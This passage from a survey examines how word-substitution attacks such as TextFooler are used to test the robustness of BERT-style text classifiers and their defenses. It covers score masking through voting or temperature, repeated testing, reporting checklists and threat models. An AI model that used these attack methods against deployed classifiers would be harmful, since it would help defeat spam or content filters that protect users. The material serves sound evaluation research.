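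Results also differ for a defense that Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. It adds attacked texts to the training set and blends the internal representations of pairs of training texts. On AG News, their RoBERTa model kept 56.3% accuracy under TextFooler with blending and 44.6% with ordinary data augmentation. In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, blending did not help: BERT kept 37.5% with it and 38.6% with ordinary augmentation. The difference could come from the model or from the limits on the attack.

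### FreeLB in three papers

At least three papers, including the benchmark, report results for FreeLB against TextFooler on AG News. The benchmark used BERT. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, used RoBERTa, and Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The table lists all three papers' results by the model defended.

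| Model | TextFooler's settings | Accuracy under attack, undefended | With FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50 nearest GloVe vectors | 15.8% | 24.6% | 8.8 points |
| BERT | Counter-fitted vectors, the four limits | 19.1% | 31.6% | 12.5 points |
| DeBERTa | TextAttack's defaults | 31.6% | 44.1% | 12.5 points |

FreeLB's accuracy varies by almost 20 points, but the accuracy of the undefended models already varies by 16, so most of the variation comes from the models and the attacks. The gain from FreeLB is fairly stable.

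The source of synonyms probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows. Ordinary GloVe vectors allow more antonyms as substitutes than counter-fitted vectors do, which makes the attack stronger. Zeng and colleagues found that TextFooler with GloVe synonyms reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News to 5.6%, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark.

DeBERTa had the highest accuracy of the three under attack, even though its attack had no cap on changed words, which should have lowered its accuracy. DeBERTa may be harder to fool on this dataset. It was not harder to fool than BERT on MR, where Raina and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced DeBERTa's accuracy to 17.8% and BERT's to 21.0%.

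The papers also didn't all use the same norm for FreeLB, the setting that limits how far it may shift the word vectors. Raina and colleagues set it to 1, while the usual value is about 0.01. When Li, Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 1, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%. PGD, a similar defense, improved even more, from 21.8% to 45.2%.

This may explain why the ranking of the two defenses changes. FreeLB beats PGD by 2.3 and 6.8 points in the first two papers but trails it by 1.7 points in the third. If a paper carefully chooses the norm for a new defense but leaves an older defense's norm at 0.01, the new defense could show a large lead that has little to do with either method.

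Against TextFooler on IMDB, FreeLB looks like a useful defense in the benchmark but an almost worthless one in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. The benchmark reports 29.4% accuracy under attack with FreeLB and 10.3% without a defense. Zeng and colleagues report 3.5% and 0.5%.

### Voting hides the scores

Defenses such as SAFER and RanMASK classify variants of a text and combine the results by averaging the scores or counting votes. Suppose replacing a word lowers the correct label's score from 0.99 to 0.60 in all 100 variants. The average falls by 0.39, so the attack can detect that the word matters. The vote remains 100 to 0, so under voting the attack detects no change and stops trying to replace the word.

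Zeng and colleagues tested SAFER and RanMASK with BERT on AG News. The table shows the accuracy of each method under TextFooler, with 5% or 90% of the words hidden for RanMASK.

| Defense | Average of scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 47.3% | 51.9% |

Voting reverses the ranking, so hiding 5% of the words defends better than hiding 90%. Hiding 5% barely changes the text, so nearly all the variants get the same label and the vote count gives the attack almost no information. Hiding 90% makes the labels vary more, so the vote count still shows which replacements have an effect.

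The benchmark gives the same voting figures for SAFER and for RanMASK with 5% of words hidden, down to the decimal. The two papers share several authors, and the figures probably come from the same runs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Zeng et al. and Li, Xu et al. both recommend averaging for comparing defenses. Voting may still help a deployed classifier, because it makes a real attacker's search harder too. But label-only attacks don't use scores, so a voting defense needs to be tested against at least one of them.

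### Extreme confidence

Very high confidence can also hide a single model's scores. Raina and colleagues show that a classifier can look up to three times as robust simply because it assigns almost all the probability to one class for every input.

A classifier first computes a number $l_c$ for each label $c$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

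The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Neither changes which label has the highest probability, so accuracy on unaltered texts stays the same.

In the earlier example, deleting "perfect" lowered the review's positive score from 0.99 to 0.55, more than deleting any other word. With $T=0.01$, the 0.55 would become about 0.999999998, and the other scores would be even closer to 1. Computers usually store these scores with about seven significant digits, so all of them would round to exactly 1, and every word would have an importance score of zero.

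With only two labels, changing the temperature doesn't affect which of two texts has the higher score, so TextFooler would make the same choices if the arithmetic were exact. The ranking is lost only when the computer rounds the scores. An evaluator who has the logits can recover it by choosing a more suitable temperature.

Raina and colleagues chose this temperature using labelled texts, so that the model's confidence better matched how often it was right. They attacked the rescaled model and then tested the altered texts on the original one. Both versions always assign the same label to a text, so a text that fools one also fools the other.

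The table shows accuracy under attack for DeBERTa on MR, before and after rescaling. "Normalized" means the researchers scaled every training update to the same size. DDi is a form of adversarial training that includes this step.

| Model | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
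| Ordinary training, normalized | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD, normalized | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

The model in the second row is the clearest case. It gives the same labels as the ordinary model, so it has the same weaknesses, yet its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to triple.

The other rows show that researchers can cause the problem by accident. DDi models' average confidence on unaltered texts was 99.97% with normalized updates and about 97% without them. Rescaling removed nearly all of DDi's apparent advantage over the ordinary model.

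A very high temperature can also obstruct an attack by making all the scores nearly equal. On AG News, a very high temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%, while a very low one raised it to 84.8%. The simple rescaling method didn't work on the MR model with nearly equal scores, so Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which the attack was most effective, which takes much longer.

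An outside attacker who sees only rounded scores may be unable to rescale them. A system that returns only rounded scores is therefore harder to attack through its scores, but an attack that uses only labels can still exploit its weaknesses.

Training at a high temperature, by contrast, gave a smaller improvement that remained after rescaling. With normalized updates and $T=200$ during training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

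### Attacking the defended model afresh

Some papers attack the original model once and then test every defended model on the same altered texts. This takes little compute, but Si and colleagues show that it can make a model with no defense look robust.

TextFooler reduced a BERT model's accuracy on IMDB to 3.5%. When BERT was retrained on the same data with only the random seed changed, the new model classified 76.6% of the old altered texts correctly, but a fresh attack reduced its accuracy to 1.6%. A second retrained model scored 76.2% on the old altered texts and 2.5% under a fresh attack.

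An attack stops as soon as it fools the model, so many altered texts probably only just cross the boundary between two labels. Another model's boundary is in a slightly different place, and the same texts may no longer cross it. The new model has its own weak points, and finding them requires a new search against that model.

Ordinary data augmentation did well on existing adversarial texts but gave little protection against new attacks. On IMDB, it raised BERT's accuracy under a new TextFooler attack only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Some researchers hadn't reported which kind of test they used, so Si and colleagues had to email them to find out.

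Texts that fooled one model can still show that a fresh attack on another isn't working properly. Raina and colleagues tested the DDi model on texts that had fooled the ordinary DeBERTa.

| Attack | DDi's accuracy on transferred texts | Under a fresh attack | Under a fresh attack with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 52.5% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PWWS | 50.0% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 48.5% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

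A fresh attack can adapt to the model, so it should normally do more damage than texts transferred from an attack on another model. In all three cases it did less, which suggests that something was blocking its search. Rescaling the scores made the fresh attacks do far more damage than the transferred texts.

### A newer defense under the 2021 limits

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adopted the benchmark's attack limits and tested 1,000 texts per dataset. Its defense adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a text and uses a trained layer to remove it. It averages ten of these denoised representations before choosing a label.

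Their results for FreeLB++ on BERT are within 3.3 points of the benchmark's for all three attacks on both AG News and IMDB. With 1,000 texts in each study, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that common limits make results more comparable.

Other results agree less closely. TextFooler left an undefended BERT with 10.2% accuracy on AG News, compared with 19.1% in the benchmark. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, the InfoBERT defense kept 30.7%, compared with 11.3%. The attack limits were supposed to be the same, so the differences may come from how the models were trained or how the data was split.

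*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests defenses for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results, against the same classes of attack. These include misspellings, word swaps and inserted text. The aim is to find out whether training against one class also protects against the others, which a benchmark limited to word substitution can't show.

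### Random defenses need repeated tests

DiffuseDef, SAFER and RanMASK make random choices each time they classify a text, so the same text can receive different scores. A single test can therefore overstate or understate how well these defenses resist an attack.

Suppose a randomized defense misclassifies each altered text on 2% of calls. An attack that tries 300 altered texts has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one error, which counts as a success. If the researcher submits the same text again, the classifier will get it right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore need to resubmit each successful text many times and report how often the classifier gets it wrong.

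Randomness can also make a defense look too strong. If the score changes from call to call, it's hard to tell whether deleting a word mattered. An attacker can reduce the noise to a fifth by averaging 25 calls, but ranking the words of a 44-word story would then take 1,125 queries, about half of the 2,200 that the benchmark allows. Averaging also requires bypassing TextAttack's cache of earlier answers.

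DiffuseDef raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News to 84.5%, from 54.7% with FreeLB++ alone, and roughly doubled the number of queries. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher query counts of such defenses partly to random variation in the scores, which makes vulnerable words harder to find. Some of the gain may therefore come from hindering the attack's search. High accuracy under TextFooler doesn't rule this out, since an ordinary DeBERTa reached 84.8% on the same dataset with a low temperature alone.

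On IMDB, DiffuseDef kept 82.1% accuracy under TextFooler but only 28.2% under SemAttack, a stronger attack with access to the model's gradients. FreeLB++ kept 3.4% under SemAttack, so DiffuseDef still helped considerably, but far less than the TextFooler result suggests.

Testing a defense may require an attack designed against it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys four defenses that remove noise in a similar way, three of them for text classifiers. It finds that nobody had yet tested any of them with an attack that follows the gradients through the noise-removal step.

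Researchers also need to repeat the training, because a defense can work well in one run and poorly in another. In one version of DDi, accuracy under DeepWordBug averaged 54.0% across training runs, with a spread of ±26.2 points. After Raina and colleagues rescaled the scores, the average fell to 28.0% and the spread to ±4.3 points. Most of the variation evidently came from how overconfident each model became.

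## What an attack or defense paper should report

Readers can adjust for a loose threshold or a small query budget only if they know about it. Researchers have proposed several sets of reporting rules, each of which would have prevented only some of the problems described so far.

### Separating the search from the constraints

Morris and colleagues urge researchers not to introduce a new search method and new constraints in the same comparison, because either could explain a higher success rate. They compared greedy and genetic search on BERT under TextFooler's constraints, as described earlier, and also under the tightened ones. They ran each attack on 1,000 MR reviews.

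| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Tightened | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Tightened | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the search method moves the success rate by at most 4 points, while changing the constraints moves it by more than 80. The genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints. But if a paper had introduced the genetic search together with the tightened constraints, its 12.0% success rate would have looked far worse than TextFooler's 91.1%.

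Yoo and colleagues make the same case and add that researchers should count queries. They report their own settings in enough detail for readers to question them. They set the same minimum of 0.9 on all three of their similarity measures, citing the finding that high thresholds preserve meaning. But an angular similarity of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 18°, while a cosine of 0.9 allows up to 26°, and BERTScore isn't based on a single angle.

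### Scoring the model instead of the attack

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that someone who wants to know how robust a model is should not test it with just one attack chosen by intuition. Their toolkit makes eight kinds of changes to a text, including typing errors, synonyms, altered word endings and irrelevant sentences added at the end. It labels each kind as typical of ordinary users, malicious attackers or both.

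The toolkit also reports two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every altered version correctly, so it shows how the model performs when an attacker keeps trying. The average score is the share of altered versions that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the texts, so it shows how the model performs on a typical altered text. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 versions of each of 1,000 film reviews from SST-2. With malicious typing errors in 5% of the characters, chosen without any information from the model, RoBERTa's average score was 90.1% and its worst-case score was 35.5%.

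They combine the results for different amounts of change into a final score. If $\theta_1$ is the score for the most heavily altered texts and $\theta_n$ the score for the most lightly altered ones, they set $V_1=\theta_1$ and calculate

$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t$$

up to $V_n$. With their choice of $\beta=0.5$, half the weight goes to the lightest changes. They recommend a smaller $\beta$ to emphasize heavily altered texts in high-stakes uses, but the formula does the opposite. At $\beta=0.2$, the lightest changes get 80% of the weight.

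The weighting is meant to favour valid texts, since light changes are less likely to alter the meaning. This works better for some kinds of change than for others. Three annotators judged 50 successful attacks of each kind at each level. With 5% of the words changed, all the texts with altered word endings were valid, but only 44% of the texts with synonyms were. The synonym score therefore gives half its weight to a level at which most successful attacks are invalid.

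Chen and colleagues also reject using a single similarity threshold for every kind of attack. A filter might discard a review containing "chancs" and "takke" as unnatural, although ordinary users make such mistakes and readers understand them.

### General reporting rules

Other reporting rules apply to all experiments on language models. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows that which of two models does better can depend on how many settings the researchers tried. On one sentiment task, logistic regression did better than a neural network when researchers tried fewer than ten settings for each, and worse when they tried more.

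They therefore recommend reporting the expected best result for each number of tries. For $n$ random tries, they estimate it as

$$\sum_v v\left[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right]$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of observed results at or below $v$, or strictly below it. The benchmark of eleven defenses gives a simple example. FreeLB kept 30.5% accuracy under TextFooler with one norm and 45.8% with another. Treated as two random tries, these results give an expected best of 38.2% for one try and 42.0% for two.

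The second figure is too low. The best of these two results is 45.8%, but the formula allows for drawing the same result twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is biased and derives an unbiased one. The recommendation to report the number of tries still holds.

Dodge and colleagues also explain when results with unequal budgets still support a conclusion, and their reasoning applies to attacks. If one attack succeeds more often than another with fewer queries, giving it more queries wouldn't reverse the result. But if it used more queries, they may be the reason it succeeded more often.

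In a check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a major language-processing conference, none reported every item on the reporting checklist. About 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the range of values tried. Code was available for 30%.

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. ACL 2021's *Reproducibility Checklist* includes a clear definition of each evaluation measure, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and code with its dependencies. Readers need the definition of success rate because the same attack run can score 69%, 75%, 77% or 84% depending on which definition is used. The organizers warn in ACL 2021's *Reproducibility FAQs* that no checklist can cover everything needed to reproduce every paper.

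The table matches problems from earlier sections with the rules that address them.

| Problem | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack came from looser constraints | Test both searches under the same constraints |
| A defense works against one attack but not another | Test several kinds of change |
| A new defense gets more tuning than an older one | Report the number of tries and the range of values |
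| A success rate has an unclear denominator | Define the measure |
| TextAttack cut BERT-Attack's replacements from 48 to 8 | Report package versions |
| TextFooler's similarity formula leaves out π | None directly, though released code reveals it |

### What the checklists changed

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses and found evidence that authors reported more about their settings and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. Only 46% said they would release their code. Submissions with more "yes" answers also had a higher acceptance rate, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes".

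ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the ACL conferences, now uses a broader checklist based partly on the one by Dodge and colleagues. It covers ethics and social impact as well as experimental settings and package versions. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied the checklist answers for papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and found that authors complied more often with the questions on reproducibility than with those on risks or human participants.

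Some authors filled in the checklist carelessly. In the main track, 6% of checklists contained logical contradictions, and authors often cited the same section of their paper for unrelated questions. When a "no" answer required an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were empty or at most ten words long, though a short explanation can be adequate.

The current checklist has no question that specifically covers the number of raters per text, the pass mark, the query budget or the reference text for a similarity score, so even a carefully completed checklist for an attack paper can omit them. It does have a question about the instructions given to human participants, and the answer would show whether raters judged "similarity" or meaning.

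### One standard or several attackers

Reporting rules leave open which attack to run. Researchers could either follow one fixed standard or declare in each paper a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows about the classifier and is allowed to change.

Image researchers have a fixed standard in *RobustBench* (2020), which tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, and gives access to more than 80 robust models. Its developers also invite attacks designed against particular defenses, so that new defenses don't merely adapt to AutoAttack. Such attacks matter because few defenses have withstood them, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

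Text researchers would benefit from a shared standard for threat models too. Without one, they can each choose the attacker that their own method handles best. When two teams tested FreeLB++ under the same attack limits, their results differed by at most 3.3 points.

But a fixed standard can be wrong for a particular purpose. Berger and colleagues found TextAttack's benchmark constraints too strict for research on search methods. *Auto-ART* (2026) objects to tests like those in the image standard, which limit changes by a single mathematical measure, because real attackers combine several kinds of change.

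*WADBERT* (2026) shows how a standard built for reviews can fail elsewhere. The paper tests WADBERT, a detector of attacks hidden in web requests, against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE. The requests altered by BERT-Attack had similarity scores above 0.92, but such scores don't guarantee that a request is still valid or that the hidden attack still works, so an altered request that does nothing would count as a success.

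A spam filter and a review classifier need different tests for similar reasons. The table describes one plausible threat model for each.

| | Spam filter | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the text | A sender who wants spam delivered | Ordinary customers who word the same opinion differently |
| What that person sees | Whether a test message arrives | Nothing |
| Permitted changes | Misspellings and added text, if the offer and link survive | Natural wording with the same opinion |
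| Errors that count | Spam classified as legitimate | Any wrong label |
| Useful score | Worst case within a query budget | Average over many versions |

A spam sender gains nothing if the filter blocks a legitimate message, so an overall success rate that combines this error with missed spam could badly misstate the risk. A company worried about paid fake reviews would need a different threat model for its review classifier.

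The best compromise is to test both in a shared setting, so that readers can compare the paper with earlier ones, and under a declared threat model, to support any claim about real use. A paper that introduces a search method should put the shared setting first, because its main claim is a comparison. The threat model matters more for a deployed spam filter.

### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

A small audit covers eight papers found in two searches of the preprint server arXiv. The first search, for black-box word-substitution attacks since June 2025, returned *OASIS* (2026), *LBA*, *PivotAttack*, *WADBERT* and the paper by Belde and colleagues. The second, for defenses since January 2025, returned six papers, and the audit includes three of them: the one by Singh and colleagues, *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) and *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*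 (2025). It leaves out the other three, whose search results showed no attack settings. This exclusion favours papers that report their settings, so the results describe only these eight papers.

A dash marks an item that the audit doesn't cover, though the paper may still report it. The audit doesn't cover exact model weights, sample sizes or code for any of the eight papers.

| Paper | Constraints | Queries | Choice of words | Victim models | Measure | Human check |
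|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OASIS* | Sentence similarity, threshold – | Fixed and varied budgets | – | WordCNN, WordLSTM, DistilBERT, Qwen2.5 | Success rate, denominator – | – |
| *LBA* | – | Three budgets per dataset | – | BERT | Success rate, denominator – | Ten volunteers |
| *PivotAttack* | Limit on changed words depends on queries left | Budget of 100, others for two datasets | Finds words that hold the label in place | BERT | Success rate, denominator – | – |
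| *WADBERT* | – | Counts given, budget – | By gradient for one attack | WADBERT | Accuracy under attack | – |
| Belde and colleagues | No cap on changed words | Average over successes | By sentence, then word | DistilBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 | Success rate, defined by an equation | – |
| Singh and colleagues | No similarity or part-of-speech check | Average given, budget – | – | WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT | Accuracy under attack | – |
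| *Reformulation is All You Need* | – | – | – | – | Accuracy on altered texts after defense | – |
| *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* | – | – | – | BERT, BERT-large, RoBERTa | Clean accuracy, success rate, accuracy under attack | – |

The three papers on label-only attacks give results for several query budgets, so readers can compare methods at more than one budget. *WADBERT* includes an attack that uses the model's gradients, and warns that that attack's query count isn't comparable with those of black-box attacks.

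*OASIS* measures similarity with the same module that its attack uses as a constraint, which favours the attack.

*Reformulation is All You Need* describes attacking models with four methods and "subsequently" defending them. This suggests that the attacks ran against undefended models and that the defense then processed the altered texts. If so, the results don't show how the defense would handle an attack that queries the defended model. The wording is ambiguous, and one sentence stating which model the attack queried would clarify it.

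The paper on transfer learning reports clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack, so a reader can check the denominator of the success rate. In one test, the three values were 78.0%, 25.4% and 58.2%. Since 0.780 × (1 − 0.254) is 0.582, the success rate must be calculated only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

The same paper's results also support testing with more than one attack. Training BERT first on another dataset, labelled HS, raised the success rate of A2T, a word-substitution attack, from 25.4% to 33.0%, but lowered TextFooler's from 66.7% to 64.1%. Testing with A2T alone would have suggested that the extra training made the model easier to fool, while testing with TextFooler alone might have suggested the opposite.

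### A completed reporting form

The form below describes the tightened TextFooler of Morris and colleagues on MR. The last column lists what the paper's main text leaves out, with the answer in parentheses where the appendix, the code or another source supplies it.

| Item | Reported | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Altered texts should keep their meaning and grammar and not look suspicious | A specific attacker or use |
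| Replacements | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Number per word |
| Word constraint | Cosine of at least 0.9 | – |
| Sentence constraint | Cosine of at least 0.98, checked at every step | Encoder (a version of BERT), and whether it reads the whole text or a window |
| Grammar constraint | No added errors in LanguageTool | LanguageTool version |
| Search method | The same greedy search as TextFooler | Ranking rule (by deletion, as in TextFooler) |
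| Queries | 27.1 on average | Any budget, and whether the average includes failures |
| Victim model | BERT, fine-tuned on MR | Exact weights |
| Sample | 1,000 texts | How the team chose them |
| Success rate | 10.6% of correctly classified texts | Clean accuracy |
| Human check | Meaning rated 4.18 out of 5; workers spotted alterations with 58.8% accuracy | Raters per text for meaning (ten) |
| Code | Released, built on TextAttack | TextAttack version (0.2.10) |

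Each result needs its own form because settings can change within a paper. For example, Morris and colleagues report a success rate of 14.8% for the tightened attack on MultiNLI in one table and 14.3% in another, without explaining the difference.

Because the clean accuracy is missing, a reader cannot convert the 10.6% success rate into accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack would be 76.9% if the clean accuracy were 86.0%, as for the TextFooler paper's BERT, but 86.9% if it were 97.2%, as another paper reports for BERT on MR.
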